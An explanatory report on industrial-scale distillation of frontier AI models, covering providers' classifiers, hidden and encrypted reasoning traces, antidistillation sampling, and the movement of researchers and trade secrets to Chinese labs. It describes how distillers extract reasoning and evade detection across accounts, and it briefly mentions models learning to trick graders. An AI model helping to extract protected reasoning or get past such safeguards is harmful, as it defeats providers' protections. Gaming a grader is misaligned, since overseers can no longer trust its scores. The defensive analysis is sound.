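A single distillation query usually looks harmless. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Providers therefore check individual requests and look for patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business, though a fast-growing start-up could match all three.

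Providers check individual requests with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. Anthropic's distillation classifier has two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* had already explained this kind of design for detecting prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying customers, because it never refuses a request itself. An earlier version without this division had increased the computing required by 50 per cent.

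OpenAI also trains its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. It uses classifiers to check the customer's input, the model's answer and the commands the model sends to outside tools, which could reveal its reasoning.

A provider can answer a flagged request with a weaker model instead of refusing it. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 passed requests that its classifiers labelled as distillation to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told the user. A customer flagged by mistake still got an answer and knew why it might be worse than usual.

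The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's account of its own defences gives no such rate. If a provider handled 100 million requests a day, 1 per cent of them from distillers, a classifier that caught 90 per cent of those and had a false positive rate of up to 0.1 per cent would block 900,000 distillation requests and up to 99,000 honest ones. If most distillers then left and their share fell to 0.1 per cent, it would block 90,000 distillation requests and still up to 99,900 honest ones, so more than half the blocked requests could be mistakes.

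An agent that makes 200 requests during a task would have up to an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. They probably cluster, however, so that a few customers with unusual work get most of them. Anthropic also charges for the requests it blocks, which it acknowledges is a disadvantage.

### Locking up reasoning traces

Providers can hide reasoning traces, the material that distillers value most. Google once showed users Gemini's traces but quickly hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. But a model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each new step. Providers can send the encrypted trace to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. This saves the provider from storing it, as Tom's Hardware explains. Outside researchers have nevertheless recovered some encrypted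 traces.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now tie a trace to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company's API compares the instructions, tools and earlier messages with the ones Claude had when it wrote the trace, and returns an error if anything has changed. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a trace, or an account linked to it, can use it again. This makes saved transcripts less useful to distillers who move to new accounts after a ban. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models discard the affected reasoning instead of returning an error. OpenAI's older, less protected models can no longer read the newer models' traces.

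Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long history or change the available tools partway through a task. They now have to redesign their software or let the model lose its earlier reasoning. The model then has to reason again, which takes more tokens and time and can produce a worse answer. Both companies provide tools that shorten conversations while avoiding most of these problems. Anthropic adds that leaving earlier messages unchanged lets it reuse more of its previous computation, so some customers may save money.

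Hiding reasoning traces also makes agents harder to supervise. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) raises the objection that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions. Reasoning traces are not always reliable, but they can give a warning before an agent does something destructive. Summaries preserve some of that warning, but customers cannot check what has been left out.

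OpenAI's internal study of cyber skills gives a rough measure of the effect of hiding the traces. 日本時事新聞 published some of the scores as percentages. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cyber skills. The student model could use about 520,000 tokens under the largest budget and about 16,000 under the small one.

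| Test and conditions | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, small budget | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5 | 13.3 |
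| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 30.6 | 38.4 |

At the largest budget, the student trained on summaries ended up with 73 to 80 per cent of the score of the student trained on full traces. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro but widened it on ExploitBench, from 6.4 points to 9.8. The advantage of full traces is therefore more durable than the study by Javaheri and colleagues might suggest, at least for hard cyber tasks. However, OpenAI used only a light round of reinforcement learning, and more might have changed the result.

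Even so, hiding reasoning traces only reduces what a student model learns, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) also found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*.

### What the companies' own figures measure

OpenAI tested its new protections with six AI models that had the same information as an outside customer and adapted their attempts to extract reasoning to the responses they received. On average, they recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, OKDIARIO reports. The rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

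The fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent makes recovery 270 times less likely, but a distiller would use whichever route worked best. The best rate fell from 54.0 to 0.9 per cent, so the average number of attempts per success would rise sixtyfold, from about two to about 110. That is still a large improvement, and bans would make so many attempts harder. But the rate is an average over six attackers, one of which may have done much better than the rest, and real distillers may find approaches that none of the six tried. The test also compares two different models, so the new safeguards may not account for the whole fall.

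On 12 October Anthropic announced that its safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by about 90 to 99 per cent, or to a level "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to The Straits Times. The estimate comes from real traffic, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it refers to Anthropic's own infrastructure, so it may not cover copies of Claude that cloud companies host. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers switched to a method it had not noticed, the measured fall would be larger than the real one.

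It matters a great deal whether the cut was nearer 90 or 99 per cent. *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If every 20 exchanges made up one task with 20,000 tokens of distinct text, they would contain about 151 billion tokens. A 90 per cent cut would leave 15 billion, nearly four times as many as in the dataset DeepSeek used to distil R1, while a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 billion, well under half as many as in that dataset. The real amounts are probably smaller, because much of Alibaba's traffic may not have been for training.

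### Making answers worse for training

A provider can also change what its model writes so that students learn less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. As the teacher writes, the method estimates how much each possible next token would help a student and makes the more helpful ones less likely. Allouah and colleagues express the general idea with this formula:

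p_released(y | x) ∝ p_teacher(y | x) × exp(−λ × v(x, y))

Here v is how useful the output y would be to a student as training material for the prompt x, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Setting λ = 0 leaves the teacher's output unchanged. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it estimates v using a small stand-in model. Antidistillation sampling does this by estimating how training on each token would change the stand-in's errors, which takes a lot of computation.

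Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper method called Product-of-Experts. It treats an output as useful when the teacher considers it much more likely than the stand-in does, and the formula then becomes a blend of the two models:

p_released ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_stand-in^γ

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the stand-in affects the released probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives one token 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, while the stand-in gives them 40 and 60. With γ at 0.65, the released probabilities are about 62 and 38 per cent. The teacher becomes less likely to write the token that the weaker stand-in would have missed, and sometimes the answer needs that token to be correct.

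Allouah and colleagues tested both defences on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder ones. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion. One version of the student weighted all the teacher's text equally, while the other gave more weight to the most useful examples. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved and how long the teacher took to write.

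| Problems and defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, useful examples favoured | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

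On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the student's score by 23 points if the distiller trains on all examples equally, but by only about five if the distiller favours the useful ones. The teacher also loses about five points, so the provider would make its product worse for every customer by about as much as it hurt the distiller, and would take almost three times as long to write each answer. The tradeoff is better on MATH, where the teacher loses less than a point, but the student loses only about two.

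These are small models, and a distiller could do more than reweight the text it has, for instance by choosing better prompts. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat the measured leakage as a minimum. They also found that antidistillation sampling made the traces less readable than Product-of-Experts did. In one example, the teacher started a spaceship problem sensibly and then kept repeating the word "raiding".

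Another approach is to let the teacher write normally and have a language model rewrite the trace afterwards. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that this made traces much less useful to students without lowering the teacher's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues found that the method could considerably reduce the quality of the traces. Rewriting can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that students pick up in training. Ma and colleagues could detect it in the student with almost no false alarms. A watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but it could give a provider much better evidence that a rival had trained on its outputs than account logs do.

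*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences that change a model's outputs and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest distiller. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers cannot yet compare such defences properly because assumptions about the attacker differ. Tests often leave out distillers who choose their queries strategically or process the answers before training.

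### Should suspected distillers get worse answers?

A provider could limit the harm to honest customers by altering only the answers it sends to suspects. The NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillation attempts. A distiller that did not notice would pay for data that taught its model little or made it worse, whereas a banned distiller would know to open a new account.

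The same secrecy makes mistakes more harmful. A customer who loses an account knows something is wrong and can appeal, but a programmer who gets slightly worse code may simply use it. Transfer stations increase this risk because they mix distillers' requests with those of other customers.

Distillers may also be better than ordinary customers at noticing the change. The advisory describes Chinese companies using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. They can send the same question through several accounts and compare the answers, whereas most customers see only one answer. Openly switching a flagged user to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, alerts distillers but is much safer for anyone flagged by mistake.

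### When one provider tightens alone

Anthropic's safeguards may have led distillers to use OpenAI's models instead. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Information's anonymous sources said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose API defences were looser. No one has published logs or training data that would confirm this, and none of DeepSeek, Moonshot or OpenAI had confirmed it when IBTimes UK wrote its story.

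The account is plausible. OpenAI's test shows that GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards were weak, and the better-protected GPT-6.2 models came out only on 17 November. The timing is tight for DeepSeek, though. If "1017" stands for 17 October, DeepSeek's model appeared five days after Anthropic announced its results, so any move to Astra must have begun earlier, while Anthropic was still introducing the safeguards.

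If distillers can move this easily, tighter safeguards at one company protect that company more than they protect the US lead. A distiller who loses access to the best model will use the next best. If that model is only a month behind, even perfect safeguards at one company would set the distiller back by roughly a month at most. The company that tightens its safeguards also bears the costs, while its competitors may collect the distillers' fees. Anthropic reports turning away trillions of tokens of traffic, and at Opus 4.5 list prices each trillion would have brought in between $5 million and $25 million.

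Sharing information could reduce this problem. OpenAI gives other model providers clues that identify distillers' accounts and methods, and it shared its findings about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and the government. The agencies also want companies to match activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because distillers spread their requests to avoid detection. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was still working to give copies of its models on partners' platforms the same protections as its own service. No company has published a measure of how much distillation this sharing prevents. Sharing could also spread mistakes, because a customer wrongly flagged by one provider might lose access to several.

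Even if US providers coordinate, they cannot control everything a student might learn from. They cannot recall answers they have already sold, and a developer can buy other customers' transcripts without opening an account. Some teachers are also open-weight models, whose weights have been published for anyone to download. Anyone who has one can read its full reasoning and train a student on its exact probabilities, and the publisher cannot stop them by banning an account. Open-weight models are only a partial substitute, however, because a student usually gains most from a teacher that is well ahead of it.

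### Selling only to vetted customers

The most restrictive option, short of not selling access to a model at all, is to sell it only to vetted customers. A distiller could then no longer replace a banned account with another fake one, and a provider with a few hundred known customers could investigate any unusual traffic. The provider would still have to trust its customers not to resell access or lose control of their accounts.

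So far, companies have mostly restricted their leading models for short periods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September that the model would go to selected organisations first, then to all paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. That barely delayed distillers. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public until it released Fable 5 with the classifiers and weaker fallback model described above.

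A longer restriction would delay distillers for about as long as it lasted. But most honest customers would lose access to the model, the provider would lose their payments, and the delay would end early if a competitor sold an equally good model to everyone.

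## What does a researcher carry to a new employer?

A provider that sells only to vetted customers can still lose the people who built its model. An honest researcher who leaves takes no files, but remembers many things that a rival would otherwise have to learn by experiment. How much the new employer gains depends on what its staff already know and how many chips it has.

### What moves and what stays behind

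A senior researcher can usually take the following to a new job:

- Which approaches failed. Developers seldom publish their failures, so each competitor may pay to repeat them.
- Data mixtures, meaning how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text a model should train on, in what order, and how to filter each source.
- How to scale up reinforcement learning: how hard the tasks should be, how many attempts to make at each, and what to do when a long run becomes unstable or the model learns to trick the grader.
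- How to run a lab, for example how to divide chips between small experiments and the main training run, and when to give up on a run.

Knowing which methods failed can save a lot of computing time. If ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and each takes two weeks to test, a lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average, or 11 weeks. A recruit who can rule out six of them cuts the average to 2.5 tests, or five weeks, and a recruit who knows which one works cuts it to one test, or two weeks.

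A researcher leaves the weights behind, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. They also leave the code, which runs to millions of lines for a frontier model, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. They may be able to rewrite the part they worked on, but have to fit it to different chips and software. They also lose access to their old employer's chips and to the colleagues who understood the other parts. The new employer can partly make up for those missing colleagues by hiring several people from the same company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complains that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025.

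### Why written instructions are often not enough

*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes how several British laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure and was first built at a Canadian defence laboratory. Collins found that no laboratory succeeded using published articles alone, or with help only from someone who had not built a working laser. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had built one, though such contact did not guarantee success.

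Builders could not always explain why their own lasers worked. Collins later gave the example of an electrical lead that had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser kept the lead short without realising that it mattered. People working from a circuit diagram had no reason to keep it short.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about bombs in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who relied on computer models that were only approximations. The designers had to judge how far a new design could safely depart from tested ones, and they learned this over years of designing bombs and seeing test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and nobody new learned the work, the skill could die out. A later generation would then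 have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons, even with all the documents.

The early history of the atomic bomb fits this argument. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own version until August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked on the American one. However, both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so missing skills can explain only part of the delay.

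AI researchers make similar judgements when they use small experiments to plan a training run that costs a hundred times as much. But software is much easier to copy than a laser or a bomb, because the same code on the same chips behaves nearly the same way. Many AI experiments take only hours or days. A lab that already trains large models has most of the necessary skills, so it may need only a few facts from a rival.

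### When knowing that something works is enough

Sometimes a competitor only needs to know that a method works. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister was the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, in May 1954, and John Landy did it less than seven weeks later. Similarly, once one AI lab has made a breakthrough, others work on reproducing it, when they might not have risked the effort before.

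Ho's first example is AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team led from the University of Washington came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information about how it worked. The team had worked on protein structure for many years, so it already had much of the tacit knowledge it needed.

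His second example is o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the details of its training method. Within months, several other labs had reasoning models, sometimes trained with several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

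R1 is the weaker of the two examples because OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models, which could also have helped DeepSeek catch up. Some of R1's savings probably came from DeepSeek's own methods, too. Still, both cases suggest that an experienced team can often reproduce a breakthrough without hiring anyone who worked on it.

### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

A recruit's secrets lose value as other people discover or publish them. The estimate cited in RAND's study of algorithmic insights, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, gives a rough idea of how fast. Let L be the number of months by which a developer's private methods are ahead of what outsiders know. If outsiders progress at the same rate, a person who knew all of those methods can offer this compute multiplier t months after leaving:

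k = 2^((L − t) ÷ 8)

Once t reaches L, the multiplier is 1, and the recruit knows no methods that outsiders lack.

| Head start in methods | Multiplier on leaving | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, a complete recipe six months ahead of the new employer's own would save it only about 2.3 months, and a recipe 12 months ahead would save about 4.6 months. The savings are smaller than the leads because much of the frontier's progress comes from using more chips. In practice the savings would be smaller still, since few people know a developer's whole recipe and the new employer needs time to apply it.

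Judgement probably keeps its value longer than facts do. A researcher who can recognise a failing training run can still use that skill on next year's methods. But they need large runs to stay in practice, and a lab with a tenth of the chips can offer fewer large runs.

### Can borrowed ideas make up for a shortage of chips?

Epoch AI's Ho doubts that ideas spreading between labs could offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Economists who study innovation consider such spillovers important, but he does not think even they would expect an effect that large.

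One reason is that it takes time to use a rival's method. Even if a poorer lab understood the method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The lab also has to work out which parts of the method matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still need to do their own research even when they borrow ideas.

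The same idea can also be worth more to a richer lab, because some methods save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Ho's example is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

Researchers also carry knowledge in both directions. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, while others go from universities and smaller labs to the richest ones, which can usually pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

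However, DeepSeek would gain more from hiring OpenAI's researchers than OpenAI would from hiring DeepSeek's. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so OpenAI can learn those without hiring anyone, but DeepSeek might be able to learn OpenAI's unpublished methods only from a former employee. Stopping that flow of knowledge could widen the gap even if the flow is far too small to close it. Ho's argument is a good reason to doubt that hiring could bring a Chinese developer level with the best US ones, but it doesn't rule out that hiring could save the developer a few months.

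### What a researcher may lawfully take

Most leading US developers are based in California, where an employer generally cannot stop staff from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of California's *Business and Professions Code* voids non-compete clauses in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Section 16600.5, in force since January 2024, makes such clauses unenforceable no matter where or when the parties signed them. An employer that tries to enforce one breaks the law, and the employee can sue. A researcher can therefore start at a rival the day after leaving, when their knowledge is most valuable. The ban makes no exception for rivals in China, although other laws may restrict the work.

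Trade-secret law still protects particular pieces of information. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a secret must have economic value because other people do not know it and could not readily work it out by proper means. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict* describes a July 2026 ruling that the owner must prove that others could not readily work out the secret by proper means, even if someone has taken the documents. Knowledge that a method fails can also be a trade secret, according to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute.

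In California, an employer can sue anyone who wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret, but not just because a former employee's new job makes disclosure likely. Many other states allow such claims under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure". California rejects the doctrine because it would in effect impose a non-compete clause. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) also cites a California ruling that employees may use their own knowledge for a new employer's benefit.

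A researcher may use years of experience with training runs, but could be sued for telling a new employer the exact data mixture a former one used. The line between general experience and confidential information is hard to draw, and even harder to enforce because a conversation may leave no record.

Proving that the new employer used a secret is also difficult. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide accused a rival of using its stolen code. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and a court accepted this as evidence because an expert thought the rival could not have developed the technology independently in that time. The same argument would be weaker for language models, since several labs followed o1 within months and any of them could plausibly claim to have worked independently.

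### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, left with documents as well as experience. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, more than 1,000 of them according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips, the networking between them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a large model. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left.

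While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned the company's experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding was largely free to sell his experience, but not to take Google's files.

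In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the relevant time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

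The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months but far below the maximum of ten years for each count. In August Chhabria had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". Either way, Ding was able to keep uploading files for almost a year.

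### xAI's suits over departing staff

xAI first sued one of its own engineers, Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It accused him of stealing its "entire code base", and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that he also faced a criminal investigation. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its offer.

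Later that month xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that she wrote that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent", though xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees.

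xAI's revised complaint centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. He had allegedly revealed how xAI used reinforcement learning to train its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time with no chance to amend it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She held that xAI had alleged at most "passive receipt" of secrets, which is not enough. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that she considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring. The earlier order against Li had also weakened xAI's case, because he never started the job in which OpenAI might have used what he knew.

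xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI asked for about $1 million in legal fees, but a judge refused on 30 September because xAI's claims were not "objectively specious", as reported by Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI over consumer devices, making the sort of allegations that xAI's suit lacked. According to Mondaq, Apple alleges that an OpenAI executive told Apple employees to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to job interviews, and that a former Apple engineer kept downloading Apple's files while working for OpenAI. OpenAI denies the allegations. In October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's proprietary information, according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back*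 (2026).

### Were the secrets more urgent than the weights?

Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets needed protection before weights was mainly about timing. In June 2024 he argued roughly as follows:

1. Developers were running short of public text to train on, so further progress would depend on new methods such as reinforcement learning.
2. The leading US labs were inventing those methods at that moment, and a rival without them might get stuck.
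3. Stolen methods would stay useful for later models, while stolen GPT-4 weights would soon be obsolete.
4. The labs' security was too weak to keep the methods secret. He cited Ding, who had got Google's code out by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and turning the notes into PDF files.

Some later evidence supports him. OpenAI previewed o1 three months after the essay, and reinforcement learning proved as important as he had expected. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code, and that he suspected China of trying to steal them. Amodei has an interest in stricter protection, but a departing employee could easily remember a secret that short.

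The best evidence against him is how quickly other labs followed o1. OpenAI had kept its training method secret, yet DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the o1 preview and published an account of how it had trained the model. Leaks could explain part of this speed, and better security might then have extended OpenAI's lead. But no one has shown that leaks contributed, and DeepSeek could also have succeeded through its own research, helped by knowing that the approach worked.

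Aschenbrenner's estimate that the secrets were worth a computing cluster ten or more times larger also looks high for most of them. He assumed that better algorithms make compute about three times as productive each year, so a tenfold advantage would require about two years of progress that rivals could neither learn about nor reproduce. His estimate would be more plausible for a breakthrough that was much larger than usual and hard to rediscover.

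Aschenbrenner's reason for protecting the secrets first also weakens as AI models do more of the research. Epoch AI's Ho judged in April 2026 that models were speeding up their developers' research noticeably but not decisively, but expected that to change within a few years. A thief with the weights and enough chips could then use the stolen model to invent new methods. Aschenbrenner had expected this too, so he also wanted developers to start securing the weights early.

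## How much frontier experience has moved to China with people?

Press reports keep naming the same few people who worked on leading models at US companies and then joined Chinese developers. Most of them moved in 2025 or 2026, and some now run large research groups. Nobody has published a full count of such moves. The big studies of AI talent mostly measure other things, such as where conference paper authors earned their undergraduate degrees.

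### Researchers who left US labs

The best count of recent moves comes from three headhunters in China and San Francisco who specialise in AI and were quoted by the Financial Times in April 2026. Over the previous 12 months they had helped 30-odd researchers move from the US to China, compared with fewer than ten the year before, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *연구 지휘권·제조 공급망까지… 해외 인재 끌어당기는 中*.

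Three recruiters see only part of the market, because companies also hire people directly, so the number is probably higher. But some of those 30 may have come from universities, or from companies that don't build frontier models. Recruiters also have an interest in making the market sound busy. The rise is steep enough that it probably reflects a real change, although the three recruiters may have won a larger share of the business.

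The table shows the moves that matter most for language models.

| Researcher | Work in the US | Role in China | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | 17 years at Google, on machine translation and the Gemini models; vice-president of research at Google DeepMind | Head of basic research at Seed, ByteDance's main AI group | February 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI's Operator, which controls a computer, and Deep Research, which finds sources and writes reports | Chief AI scientist at Tencent, in charge of language models and AI infrastructure | December 2025 |
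| Zhou Hao | Reinforcement learning for Gemini at Google DeepMind | Researcher at Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory | January 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | Computer vision at Google and OpenAI | Vision-language models at Tencent | July 2026 |

Of the four, Zhou probably had the most unpublished knowledge. The Business Times' *归国者* describes him as the former head of reinforcement learning for Gemini, and developers publish little about how they scale up such training. He had worked on three generations of the model, so he would also know which approaches Google had dropped.

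Much of Yao's best-known work was already public. He helped to develop ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine, and Tree of Thoughts, in which it explores several routes to a solution, and both were published as academic papers. Operator and Deep Research had been on sale for most of a year when he joined Tencent, so competitors already knew that such agents worked. However, OpenAI has not published its full method for building either, and Yao would know parts of it.

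Wu's most useful knowledge may be about running a very large lab. At ByteDance he reports directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. Tencent put Yao in charge of both the algorithms for its Hunyuan models and the systems that train and run them on many chips. Recruits this senior can redirect the work of hundreds of people, so a headcount understates how much these few moves could matter.

Not every move of this kind helps Chinese language models. One researcher credited on OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and GPT-4 report left the company in 2023 and founded a robotics start-up in Shenzhen in 2024. He chose robotics partly because China has the suppliers and hardware.

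### Can anyone see the effect in the models?

No published evidence ties an improvement in a Chinese model to any of these hires. The closest thing is Tencent's claim, reported by The Business Times, that activity around Hunyuan has increased markedly since Yao arrived. More activity could mean more staff, more experiments or more frequent releases, none of which shows that the models improved because of what Yao had learned at OpenAI.

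The effects of hiring and distillation are especially hard to separate at Alibaba. Anthropic's largest distillation claim against it covers May to July 2026, a few months after Zhou joined. If Alibaba's Qwen models then got better at coding and agent tasks, Zhou's experience and Claude's answers would both be plausible causes. Each might also make the other more useful, because Zhou specialises in the reinforcement learning that follows distillation.

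ByteDance and Tencent should be easier to judge, because neither is among the companies that Anthropic or the US agencies have accused of large distillation campaigns, and ByteDance has reportedly banned the practice. Wu has also been at ByteDance long enough to influence several models. But the Chinese models that came closest to the US frontier in the 2026 estimates were from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which made none of the four hires in the table.

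This is weak evidence that the hires had no dramatic effect. Evaluators test some companies' models more often than others, and ByteDance might have done worse without Wu. Yao and Zhou have been in their jobs for less than a year and first had to learn how their new employers worked. An outsider could learn more by comparing how quickly different skills improved. If Hunyuan's agent skills improved much faster than its mathematics after Yao arrived, and other Chinese models showed no such gap, that would suggest he had made a difference.

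### Where DeepSeek's authors had been

The most detailed study of one Chinese developer's staff is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It reconstructs the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using the institutions listed for them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two papers.

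| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any affiliation in the US | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

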